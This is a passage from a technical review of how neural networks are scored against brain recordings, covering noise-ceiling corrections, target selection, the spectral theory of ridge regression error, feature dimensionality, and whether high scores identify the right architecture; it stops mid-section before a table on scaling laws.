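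A second comparison is a network that predicts each person's responses from those of the other three. It predicted better than the film-feature model across the brain, most clearly in the brain's attention network, so the other people's responses contain predictive information that the film features miss. The network's score is not a strict ceiling either, because three noisy recordings cannot supply everything predictable about a fourth person's responses.

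Researchers sometimes cap corrected scores at 1 before averaging. This lowers the average because it reduces only overestimates. Suppose two targets both have a true score of 1 but are estimated at 0.9 and 1.1. Their mean is 1.0, but capping the second score lowers the mean to 0.95. Maier and colleagues recommend a cap only for the upper end of a reported interval. For an average over targets, leaving the scores uncapped and reporting how many exceed 1 is better.

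### Noise in the fitting responses

Dividing by the ceiling does not undo the effect of noise in the fitting responses, which makes the weights inaccurate.

Suppose *p* uncorrelated features with variance 1 can express a target's signal exactly, and a researcher fits them to *n* images with little or no penalty. Noise gives each weight a random error with a variance of about σ²/*n*, where σ² is the noise variance. Across *p* features, these errors add *p*σ²/*n* to the variance of the predictions. The reliability of the predictions, meaning the share of their variance that would recur if the researcher fitted the map to new recordings, is

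$$\rho_{\text{pred}}=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\frac{p}{n}\,\sigma^2}$$

With 1,000 features and 9,000 images, ρ_pred is 0.90 for a target with 50% signal and 0.32 for one with 5% signal. The noise-corrected correlation of this perfect set of features is √ρ_pred, or 0.95 and 0.57, which matches the two targets' earlier scores with a very small penalty. Showing each fitting image three times and averaging the responses would raise the noisier target's score to 0.77 without changing the model or the test data.

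A corrected score below 1 can mean that the features lack information, or that the fitting data were too noisy to find the right weights. If the features describe two brain areas equally well, the noisier area still gets lower corrected scores.

### Correcting for unreliable predictions

The remedy is to divide by the reliability of the predictions too:

$$r^*=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{test}}\;\rho_{\text{pred}}}}$$

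If the predictions for the example voxel have a reliability of 0.60, its score rises from 0.55 to 0.36 / √(0.43 × 0.60) = 0.71.

To estimate ρ_pred, a researcher fits a separate map to each repeat of the fitting images and uses each map to predict the same test images. The correlation between these predictions is the reliability for one repeat, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability for the full number of repeats. This method requires repeats in the fitting set, which TVSD and THINGS-fMRI lack.

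In *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to fMRI responses to 165 short sounds. They fit a ridge regression on 83 sounds, test it on the other 82, and repeat this for ten random splits. A voxel's score is the median over splits of the squared correlation divided by both reliabilities, which they estimate from correlations between pairs of scans. Without the correction, errors in weights fit to so few sounds would lower the scores considerably.

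The same problem arises when researchers predict one animal's responses from another's, as Thobani and colleagues do to decide which kinds of map suit comparisons between models and brains. The features are then also recordings, so the predictions contain noise from both the weights and the other animal's responses to the test images. When the features come from a model, only the weights add noise, because the model's activations for a given image are normally the same every time.

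Random starting weights are another source of unreliability in a network's predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares networks with people's ratings of how authentic images look. It trains ten copies of each network and uses the average correlation between their predictions, over all 45 pairs, as the model's reliability, r_model. The adjusted ceiling is √(r_human × r_model). This formula requires r_human to be the reliability of the ratings, but the paper describes it as the human noise ceiling, which is already the square root of that reliability. Taken literally, that would set the adjusted ceiling too high.

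Dividing by a small, uncertain number makes the result unstable. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.20, the test reliability is 0.43 and the true reliability of the predictions is 0.20, so the correct score is 0.68. With 82 test sounds, the estimate of the predictions' reliability can easily be off by 0.10. An estimate of 0.10 gives a score of 0.96, and an estimate of 0.30 gives 0.56. If the estimate is zero or negative, the score is undefined. The score is much more stable when the predictions have a reliability of 0.80, because a typical error of 0.04 changes it by only 2% or 3%.

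Al-Tahan and colleagues exclude voxels for which either reliability is below about 0.18, a level that unrelated responses would exceed about 5% of the time. This keeps the division stable, but the reliability of the predictions depends on the model, so two models can end up with averages over different voxels. The worse model's average may then leave out the voxels it predicts worst. Scoring every model only on voxels that pass for all of them avoids this problem.

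The correction also removes only part of the fitting error. Every map in the calculation is fitted to the same images, so ridge shrinkage and errors caused by having too few images recur in all of them and look like reliable prediction. The corrected score also no longer penalises a model for having so many features that its weights are hard to estimate. That is reasonable for measuring what information the features contain, but not for measuring how well the model predicts with the data available. Scores with and without this correction should not appear in the same ranking.

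### Averaging over targets

A brain area has hundreds or thousands of targets, and how researchers combine them can change the result more than the choice of model. Suppose two targets have ceilings of 0.80 and 0.10. Model A has raw correlations of 0.40 and 0.10 with them, so its corrected scores are 0.50 and 1.00. Model B has raw correlations of 0.48 and 0.05, so its corrected scores are 0.60 and 0.50.

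| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Ratio of the means | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Weak target excluded | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The mean of the ratios corrects each target before averaging, which is how Maier and colleagues define the brain score. It gives every target the same weight, so model A wins because of 0.05 of raw correlation on a target that is almost all noise. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a raw correlation this small is about 0.03. Dividing by a ceiling of 0.10 raises the standard error to 0.3, compared with 0.03 for the strong target, so model A's lead on the weak target could easily be chance.

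The ratio of the means divides the average raw correlation, 0.25 for model A, by the average ceiling, 0.45. This is the same as averaging the corrected scores with each target weighted by its ceiling. Weak targets then count for little, which makes the result more stable without a hard cut-off. The average ceiling is the same for every model, so the ratio of the means ranks models in the same order as the average raw correlation. Mahner and colleagues can therefore compare 162 models using raw scores without changing the ranking, as long as every model is scored on the same sites.

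An error in one target's ceiling multiplies every model's score on that target by the same factor. This leaves the ranking of models on that target unchanged, but it changes how much the target counts in the average of ratios, so it can change the ranking on that average.

The median is less sensitive to extreme ratios than the mean. Corrected scores of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 1.90 have a mean of 0.80 and a median of 0.55. Kubilius and colleagues and Leutenegger both report medians. But the median ignores how well a model does on the rest of the targets. If a model improves sharply on the third of voxels that respond to faces, the median over the whole area may hardly move. The median also doesn't help when most of an area's targets are weak, because the middle score is then a noisy ratio too.

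Squared scores need to be averaged separately, because the mean of the squares generally differs from the square of the mean. If two targets have corrected correlations of 0.20 and 0.80, their mean is 0.50, whose square is 0.25, but the mean of their squares is 0.34. A reader therefore can't convert a published average correlation exactly into an average share of explained variance, or the reverse.

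### Choosing which targets to include

Most studies drop targets whose reliability is below a threshold. The published thresholds look similar but are on different scales, as converting them to single-presentation ceilings shows. The rows for Mahner and colleagues and *Multimodal Scaling Laws* assume that the reliability released with TVSD refers to single presentations.

| Study | Data | Rule for keeping a target | Ceiling at the threshold, single presentation |
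|---|---|---|---|
| *Extremely coarse learning objectives* | TVSD | reliability of one presentation above 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Mahner and colleagues | TVSD | reliability above 0.3 | 0.55 |
| *Multimodal Scaling Laws* | TVSD | reliability above 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari | NSD | ncsnr threshold of 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Leutenegger | THINGS-fMRI | reliability of 12 averaged presentations above 0.2 | 0.14 |

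*Multimodal Scaling Laws* uses a threshold of 0.1 but scores averages of 30 repeats, which raises the ceiling of a site at that threshold from 0.32 to 0.88. Leutenegger's threshold is higher, at 0.2, but the scored images appeared only once, so even a perfect model's predictions for a voxel that just passes cannot correlate with its responses at more than 0.14. The median raw correlations of about 0.1 in that study are therefore better than they look.

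*A multi-scale information geometry* keeps only the 50 most reliable sites in each area as targets. In V1, the scores therefore describe only the most reliable tenth of the 512 sites. This selection suits a study of what the most reliable sites encode, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about the whole area, because reliable sites may also respond to simpler or stronger image properties.

Selecting targets by estimated reliability can slightly bias their corrected scores, even when the selection ignores the model. Targets whose reliability is overestimated are more likely to pass the threshold. If the same estimates are then used as ceilings, the ceilings of selected targets near the threshold are too high on average and their corrected scores too low. With 30 repeats, one remedy is to select targets using half the repeats and estimate the ceiling from the other half, converting it to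 the number of presentations averaged in the scored responses.

A single threshold is hard to defend when the choice of threshold changes which model scores higher, as in the two-model example. Reporting the scores at several thresholds, with the number of targets left at each, lets readers check whether the ranking depends on that choice.

### Uncertainty across subjects

Voxels from one person are not independent measurements, because they share that person's brain, attention and scanner noise and respond to the same test images. If corrected scores vary across 5,000 voxels with a standard deviation of 0.2, treating the voxels as independent gives a standard error of 0.003, which gives almost no information about how the model would do on another person.

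It is better to average within each subject first and then across subjects, which also prevents subjects with more usable targets from dominating the score. Leutenegger's three subjects have 501, 518 and 286 reliable V1 voxels, so pooling the voxels would give the last subject 22% of the weight instead of 33%. Mahner and colleagues average over sites and then over the two monkeys.

The difference between two maps can be estimated more precisely than either map's score, as in the comparison by Adeli and colleagues. Over the four NSD subjects, their ridge regression averages 0.49 and their attention-based map 0.54, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.13 based on the variation between subjects. Although these intervals overlap, the attention-based map is better in every subject, by 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05. The mean difference is 0.05, with an interval of about ±0.015. This interval is narrower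 because subtracting within subjects removes the differences in data quality that affect both maps equally.

With few subjects, a model's lead in every subject is, alone, weak evidence that it is better. If two models are equally good, the same one will lead in both of two monkeys half the time, in all of four people one time in eight, and in all of eight people less than one time in a hundred. This particularly limits TVSD, where a model's lead can be precise for each animal and still be little evidence about macaques in general.

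To compare subjects, Thobani and colleagues take the median over target neurons for each pair of subjects, then average over both directions and all pairs. Four subjects give 12 directed pairs, but each subject appears in six of them, so one unusual brain affects half the scores. Resampling whole subjects and recomputing the average over the pairs each time therefore gives a more reliable confidence interval than treating the 12 scores as independent.

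## How feature geometry and the number of images shape the score

Even when the noise correction is right, the score depends on how many images were used to fit the map and on how the layer's activations vary across those images. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), by Canatar, Feather and colleagues, gives a formula that separates these influences. The formula adapts results from statistical physics on how well a regression predicts data left out of the fit.

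### Eigenvalues and alignment

The calculation starts from XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between images from the dual form of ridge regression. Its eigenvectors are the patterns *u*ᵢ from the singular value decomposition, each with one value per image, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values *d*ᵢ². Dividing *d*ᵢ² by the total number of images gives λᵢ, the variance of the layer's activations along direction *i*.

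The eigenvalues depend only on the model and the images. The recordings come in through the alignment, the share of response variance that lies along each eigenvector:

$$W_i=\frac{(u_i^\top y)^2}{y^\top y}$$

Suppose a voxel's centred responses to four images are 3, 1, −1, −3, and one eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½). Their inner product is 4, and the squared responses add up to 20, so this direction accounts for 16/20 = 80% of the response variance. The eigenvector (½, −½, ½, −½) accounts for the other 20%. These shares are the alignments, and they add up to 1 over all directions.

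### The error formula

Suppose a researcher fits the map on *n* images drawn at random from the full set. Each direction then has a shrinkage factor like the one in ridge regression, with an effective penalty κ in place of α:

$$s_i=\frac{n\lambda_i}{n\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\alpha}{1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j}$$

The effective penalty is larger than α because a limited number of images cannot fully separate the directions. Since *s* and κ depend on each other, a computer solves for them together. The expected squared error, as a share of the response variance, is

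$$E(n)=\sum_i W_i E_i,\qquad E_i=\frac{(1-s_i)^2}{1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j^2}$$

With no fitting images, every *E*ᵢ is 1 and the map does no better than predicting the mean. As *n* grows, *E*ᵢ falls fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. It eventually reaches 0 along every direction in which the layer varies at all and stays at 1 along the rest. The error is therefore lower when more of the response lies along the layer's high-variance directions. The formula gives squared error, so 1 − *E* corresponds to R², not to a correlation.

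### Two models with the same error

Suppose model A's layer varies equally along 100 directions, which explain 55% of a voxel's response variance. No weighted sum of its features can explain the other 45%. Model B's layer varies equally along 2,000 directions, which explain all of the variance. The recordings contain no noise, the ridge penalty α is close to zero, and the researcher fits on 1,000 images.

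Model A has fewer directions than images, so every *s* inside the layer is 1 and those directions add no error. For the 45% of the variance outside the layer, *s* is 0 and *E*ᵢ = 1 / (1 − 100/1,000) = 1.11. The total error is 0.45 × 1.11 = 0.50. The extra 0.05 arises because the variance that the features cannot express disturbs the weights, as noise would.

Model B has 2,000 directions, more than the 1,000 images. With α near zero, the shrinkage factors add up to the number of images, so each one is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. This gives *E*ᵢ = 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.50 along every direction, and the total error is also 0.50. Model A lacks almost half of the relevant information, and the regression has learned the rest perfectly, while model B contains all of the information but the regression has learned only half of it.

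Changing the number of fitting images separates them:

| Fitting images | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Canatar and colleagues summarise the contributions *W*ᵢ*E*ᵢ with two numbers. The error-mode radius *R* is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the error-mode dimension *D* is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The total error is *R*√*D*. An error of 0.50 can come from 25 directions that contribute 0.02 each, which gives *D* = 25 and *R* = 0.10, or from 2,500 directions that contribute 0.0002 each, which gives *D* = 2,500 and *R* = 0.01.

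### The test on 516 layers

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks with recurrent connections modelled on the brain. They used every activation, up to about a million per image. The recordings were V1 and V2 responses to 135 texture images, and V4 and IT responses to 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression on a random 60% of the images, with α fixed at 10⁻¹⁴, and averaged the error over five random draws.

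The predicted errors matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.90 in V1 and V2. The formula takes its eigenvalues and alignments from all the images, including the held-out 40%, so the match supports it as an explanation of a layer's error on a given image set but does not show that it can forecast a score on new images. The match also worsened as the share of images used for fitting grew. Canatar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the finite number of images, which makes the smallest eigenvalues look smaller than they are.

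Canatar and colleagues found that ridge regression and partial least squares agreed strongly on the ranking of layers in all four areas when both methods were scored by squared correlation. The agreement was only moderate when they compared ridge regression's squared errors with Brain-Score's squared correlations.

### What training changes

The formula can also combine the eigenvalues of one network with the alignments of another, which is impossible in a real network. Canatar and colleagues did this with a trained and an untrained ResNet-50. The untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster, but this hardly mattered for IT. The error was low with either set of eigenvalues as long as they used the trained network's alignments. Training therefore helps mainly by turning the layer's directions towards those along which IT responses vary. The improvement from training was clear in V2,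 V4 and IT and small in V1.

Alignment does not always determine the prediction error. When eigenvalues and alignments were swapped between early and late layers, the late layers' alignments lowered the error for IT, but the early layers' eigenvalues lowered it for V1, whichever alignments they were paired with. A layer's geometry also depends on the images. Eigenvalues fell more slowly in early layers for the texture images and in late layers for the object images.

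Real networks can also have nearly the same error with different radii and dimensions. Canatar and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them. In V2, V4 and IT the errors were nearly the same, but the adversarially trained networks had a larger radius and a smaller error-mode dimension, meaning that fewer directions accounted for their errors. Across all networks, however, the combinations of radius and dimension covered a narrower range than Canatar and colleagues had expected.

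*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found a similar case in human data, where some pretrained and randomly initialised networks predicted NSD responses about equally well but recovered different dimensions of the visual cortex's responses. The paper identifies the dimensions that recur across repeats, then measures how well a model's predictions recover each one.

### How more images change scores and rankings

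The example and the formula both imply that scores from different fitting sets are not comparable. A map fitted on BBScore's NSD images learns fewer directions than one fitted on a person's full set, so the same layer should score lower. The drop in score is larger for a layer like model B's, whose useful information is spread over many directions, so the ranking can also change.

Canatar and colleagues observed such a change in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Of the layers they plotted for IT, one near the end of the network had the lowest error with few fitting images and the highest with many. A researcher who used only one fitting size could therefore have judged that layer the best or the worst match to IT, depending on the size.

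More images reliably lower the error only if α is well chosen. Suppose 10% of the response variance for model B is noise. The table compares a near-zero α with the best α, which is 222 if each feature has variance 1.

| Fitting images | Error with α near zero | Error with the best α |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1,800 | 1.09 | 0.40 |

With α near zero, increasing the number of images from 1,500 to 1,800 makes the predictions worse than always predicting the mean response. As the number of images approaches the number of directions, the map can only just fit the noisy responses, and it needs very large weights to do so. Real layers are less affected because their eigenvalues fall off steeply, and the many weak directions act like a penalty. Canatar and colleagues relied on this effect when they fixed α near zero. Their formula also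 assumes noise-free responses, which is reasonable for averages over dozens of presentations but not for single fMRI trials. They left separately tuned penalties to later work.

A larger dataset also does not guarantee that the right model scores highest. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this with human odd-one-out judgments of objects. It fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million judgments, generated artificial judgments from each model, and checked whether that model predicted its own data best. The success rate rose with the number of fitting trials but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of trials. The errors were related to how the linear map distorted each model's geometry and to the dimensionality of the resulting features. The same could happen with neural recordings, although the study did not test them.

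The number of images used to fit the maps is separate from the number used to train the network. Passi and colleagues compared networks trained on 1,000 and 10,000 images, but fitted the maps to NSD on about 9,000 images in both cases.

### Information and ease of fitting

With 500 images, model A scores higher than model B even though model A's features contain barely half of the relevant information. The score therefore depends on both the information in a layer and how easily ridge regression can find it. Rescaling the features changes how easily ridge regression finds the information without changing the information itself.

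*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active for any image. The autoencoders learned from the vision network's activations alone, without brain data. Ridge regression on their features predicted one NSD subject's ventral visual cortex better than ridge regression on the original activations.

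The study suggests that the new features are closer to the brain's own. Another possible explanation is that, because of the ridge penalty, the score rose when the autoencoder moved useful information into directions that the regression learns from fewer images. The autoencoder's features are also a nonlinear function of the activations, which made the whole map from network to brain more flexible. Under any of these explanations, the score rose without a change to the network itself.

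### Whether high-dimensional features score better

Model B's advantage with many images raises the question of whether layers that vary along more directions generally predict the brain better. The usual measure is effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

A layer with 100 equal eigenvalues has an effective dimensionality of 100. One with eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 has an effective dimensionality of 1.2, because about 90% of its variance lies along one direction.

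In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (2024), Elmoznino and Bonner measured effective dimensionality for 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNets trained on different tasks. They averaged each channel over the image before computing the eigenvalues from 10,000 photographs. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the 168 IT recordings better. The relation also held among copies of the same layer from different networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. The relation was weaker in most other areas and absent in monkey V1, for which the images were synthetic textures.

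The simulations in the same study suggest a reason. When models differ little in dimensionality, the one best aligned with the brain predicts best. When they differ greatly and all partly overlap with the brain, models with more dimensions tend to predict better because they are more likely to include the dimensions the experiment measured. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that this would hold even if the brain's own code were low-dimensional. Their result therefore partly reflects how regression works. *Position: Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* goes further, arguing that by selecting models for their regression scores, the field has mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

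Conwell and colleagues did not find this relation among trained networks of very different designs. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that only networks of similar architecture should be compared, because normalisation layers and other design choices alter the eigenvalues for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. Canatar and colleagues found no strong relation when they used all activations. The relation appeared in IT when they averaged each channel over the image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had, but the errors were generally higher than with the full activations.

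Pooling evidently explains part of the disagreement. Architecture may explain some of the rest, since Canatar and colleagues tested a mixed group of 32 networks, and Elmoznino and Bonner still found a weaker relation in unpooled ResNet layers. The error formula gives no general rule relating effective dimensionality to the score, because the error also depends on alignment and the number of images. In the example, model B has 20 times the effective dimensionality of model A, and it scores higher than model A with 1,500 images but lower with 500.

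The number of units is an even poorer guide to the score. In 2019, Kubilius and colleagues found that layers with more than 1,000 features scored slightly better in V4 (a correlation of 0.46), but found no significant relation in IT.

### Later results on dimensionality

Recent studies often use a different measure, the local intrinsic dimension, which describes how an image's nearest neighbours are arranged. If doubling the distance from an image takes in four times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 2, as on a flat sheet. A coiled wire has a local dimension of 1, but it spreads out in three directions, so its effective dimensionality can be close to 3. A layer can therefore have a low local dimension and a high effective dimensionality.

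Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations*, fitted ridge regressions from 60 vision models to NSD. In a body-selective area, the models' R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.25. The dimension of a model's features, averaged over all neighbourhood sizes, was unrelated to its score. Models with a lower dimension in small neighbourhoods scored better, with a correlation as strong as −0.82, as did models with a higher dimension in large neighbourhoods.

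*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) is a follow-up by the same group, mainly using ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. Lower local dimension again went with higher scores, but the relation weakened in larger neighbourhoods instead of reversing. The study reduced every model's features to 300 principal components before the regression, which removes any advantage a layer might gain from having more than 300 useful directions. Larger networks and networks trained on more images also had lower local dimensions, so the dimension may only be a marker of scale.

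High dimension alone does little to raise the score. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) built random features of increasing intrinsic dimension from the language that people had heard during fMRI. Their correlation with brain responses rose with dimension but levelled off at about 0.04, while lower-dimensional layers of language and speech models exceeded 0.1.

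In trained language models, intrinsic dimension can still help identify the layers that best predict brain responses. Bavaresco and colleagues, who predicted responses in visual cortex from image captions, examined two text-embedding models layer by layer. In both, prediction peaked just after the last stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension.

The score also depends on how many feature dimensions the researcher keeps. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) first reduced its descriptions of film scenes to 64 dimensions, then repeated the analysis with 128. The scores rose substantially, and the descriptions now predicted responses across most of the cortex, including frontal regions. A claim about where the brain represents such descriptions would therefore depend on the number of dimensions kept.

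But a few dimensions can supply most of a score. In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), a map from 1,000 features predicted 12 category-selective areas in one person with an average correlation of 0.416. The 64 features with the largest weights kept about 79% of that, and the top 16 kept 65%. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced networks to fewer than 10 dimensions, the ones most widely shared with other networks, and the reduced networks' representational similarity to the brain barely changed. That measure gives most weight to high-variance dimensions, so removing low-variance ones could easily have little effect on it.

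Methods that examine dimensions one by one find many more of them. A 2024 conference paper from Bonner's laboratory reports that networks and the ventral stream share thousands of dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds that the variance of responses to natural scenes follows a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. *Why all roads don’t lead to Rome* (2025) finds a similar power law in most areas of the ventral stream but not in some higher-order ones.

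By contrast, *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* finds only a low-dimensional set of reproducible responses in early and intermediate visual cortex. It used only the NSD images that all eight people saw. There are at most 1,000 of these, which may be too few to reveal weak dimensions. If the brain does use thousands of dimensions, most of them contribute little variance each, and ridge regression needs many images to learn them. Small fitting sets would then favour models that capture only the few strongest dimensions.

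## What a high score shows about a model

A high neural predictivity score shows that weighted sums of a model's features predict a brain area's responses to new images of the kind used for fitting. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that the model processes images as the brain area does, or that the brain shares part of the model's design. They disagree about how far the score supports such conclusions.

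*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) defends prediction as a standard that gives every model the same test. Older models, hand-built from interpretable features, consistently fell short on large recordings. Accurate models also have practical uses, such as designing images that strongly drive particular neurons.

Critics object that a linear map can reweight a model's features freely, so a model may score well even if the brain uses the same information differently. They add that many models with very different designs score almost the same, so a high score may be weak evidence about which design is right.

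### Known networks in place of the brain

Nobody knows the brain's design well enough to check whether the top-scoring model is the right one. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung therefore replaced the brain recordings with the activations of a network whose architecture they knew. If the method works, the candidate model with that architecture should score highest.

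The six networks tested had different designs. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18 are convolutional, CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information across image patches with fully connected layers. Each network was the target in turn. The matching candidate had the target's architecture but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical. Ridge regression then predicted the responses of 3,000 units in each target layer from each candidate's layers, using 3,200 pictures of objects. These conditions were better than any brain experiment can offer, because the targets had no noise and the candidates always included a network with the target's architecture.

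The right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. A researcher who treated ResNet-18 as an unknown brain would have concluded from some of its layers that it had recurrent connections, which it lacks. For other layers, the right architecture had the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin.

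The images also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right architecture stood out with an identifiability index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{s_{\text{match}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}}+\bar s_{\text{other}}}$$

Here *s*_match is the matching candidate's score and s̄_other is the average score of the other candidates. Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give an index of 0.20 / 1.40 = 0.14. Pictures of objects and ordinary photographs gave higher indices than images of texture and noise for every target, even in early layers. Brain-Score uses such texture images for V1 and V2, so its comparisons in those areas may be especially poor at telling architectures apart.

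The models scientists compare with the brain are never exact copies of it, so a second test left out the target's exact architecture and checked only whether scores could identify the right family. It compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of VGG13, ResNet-34 and the transformer ViT-L/16. Scores varied widely within each family, and the two families' scores did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet-34 and one of ViT-L/16.

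The setup may have made identifying the right architecture look somewhat harder than it is. The regression penalty was selected from only five values, from 0.01 to 100, with 6,862 features and fewer images than features. Some maps may have needed stronger penalties, and overfitting could have blurred the differences between candidate models. Centred kernel alignment, which is related to representational similarity analysis and fits no map, gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some wrong architectures scored nearly as high.

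The problem persisted in the 2025 study of human odd-one-out judgments described in the previous section, where the wrong model was selected in more than a fifth of cases.

### Trained networks, untrained networks and simple baselines

A network with random weights has learned nothing about images, so a trained network should at least score higher. Leutenegger tested this in V1 with six versions of one small convolutional network, four trained with different learning rules and two untrained. With ridge regression, the version trained by backpropagation, the standard method, scored higher than its untrained counterpart in both datasets. On THINGS-fMRI, it also scored higher than the other four versions at every pooling size.

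It still scored lower than the brightness-and-contrast baseline, which involves no learning. The table lists the earlier THINGS-fMRI scores for a 4×4 grid alongside those for NSD. All are median correlations with V1 responses, not corrected for noise.

| Features | Number of features | THINGS-fMRI | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 32 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 512 | 0.086 | 0.395 |
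| Untrained network | 512 | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The correlations on NSD are higher partly because each response is an average of three presentations. The order is the same in both datasets.

The trained network's features combined with the baseline scored 0.090 on THINGS-fMRI, while the baseline alone scored 0.106. The network may still add information, because a shared penalty favours the larger set of features. Leutenegger also tried banded ridge regression, but the combination still scored below the baseline in some fits and the analysis failed its own check. It is still unknown whether these networks contain information about V1 beyond brightness and contrast.

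The conclusion also depends on the baseline. Raw pixels and a bank of Gabor filters, which detect edges at several orientations and scales, scored between −0.006 and 0.021 on THINGS-fMRI. Using only these baselines would have suggested that the networks were far better than low-level features. The brightness-and-contrast baseline lost its lead higher in the visual system, scoring below both the trained and the untrained network in an object-selective region of NSD.

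Larger networks might beat the baseline in V1, but the ridge analysis did not include any.

The ranking of trained and untrained networks under representational similarity analysis depended on the analyst's choices. Leutenegger combined several ways of scaling the model's units, measuring dissimilarity and normalising the voxels into 28 distinct analyses.

| Data | Untrained ahead | Trained ahead | Undecided |
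|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS-fMRI | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, normalised within session | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, not normalised | 1 | 10 | 17 |

These results overturn the same author's earlier claim that untrained networks match V1 better at high image resolution. They also support ridge regression, whose ranking of the networks held under every normalisation tried. But a stable ranking may not reflect how closely the networks resemble the brain, and here the top-ranked network still did worse than a description of brightness and contrast.

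### Unlike models with similar scores

The largest controlled comparison on NSD is by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. They chose 224 models to vary one property at a time, such as architecture, training task or training images, and ran more than a billion regressions.

When other properties were the same, convolutional networks and transformers predicted high-level visual cortex almost equally well, and so did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with text. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect on the scores. Many models with clearly different internal representations scored about equally high, so Conwell and colleagues suggested that the usual methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible.

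*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with far fewer networks. In another smaller study, Han and colleagues found little difference between architectures on the Brain-Score recordings, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in V2, V4 and IT. The exception was V1, where the top three models all had a front end designed to mimic known properties of V1.

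Different models may get similar scores because networks trained on natural images converge on the same useful features whatever their design, and the brain may have converged on them too. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions most similar to the brain's were the ones that many networks shared. If networks and the brain do converge in this way, the score is informative about what vision systems have in common but not about how they differ.

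This reply does not support claims about particular designs. If convolution and attention both lead to the same features, a transformer's high score is not evidence that the brain uses anything like attention. It is also hard to tell whether similar scores come from shared features, because they can also come from the geometry of the features and the regression, as the previous section showed.

### Whether better and larger models still gain

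The early case for neural networks as brain models was based partly on the finding that networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better, but that correlation has weakened.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys. As accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose, the best prediction scores fell. ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 74.3% accuracy, predicted the recordings about as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. Linsley and colleagues found the same downward trend in three IT datasets from Brain-Score.

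The networks differed in architecture, training data and training method, so the comparison can't show why the scores fell. Each monkey also saw only 14 pictures, though at many positions, and the maps used partial least squares instead of ridge regression. Linsley and colleagues also used data from an online game to train six networks to rely on the parts of each image that people find informative. These networks predicted the recordings significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks.

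Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided the mixture of causes by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. They scored each on the Brain-Score recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. They then fitted a curve to each kind of score:

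$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

*C* is the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. The table shows what the curves give.

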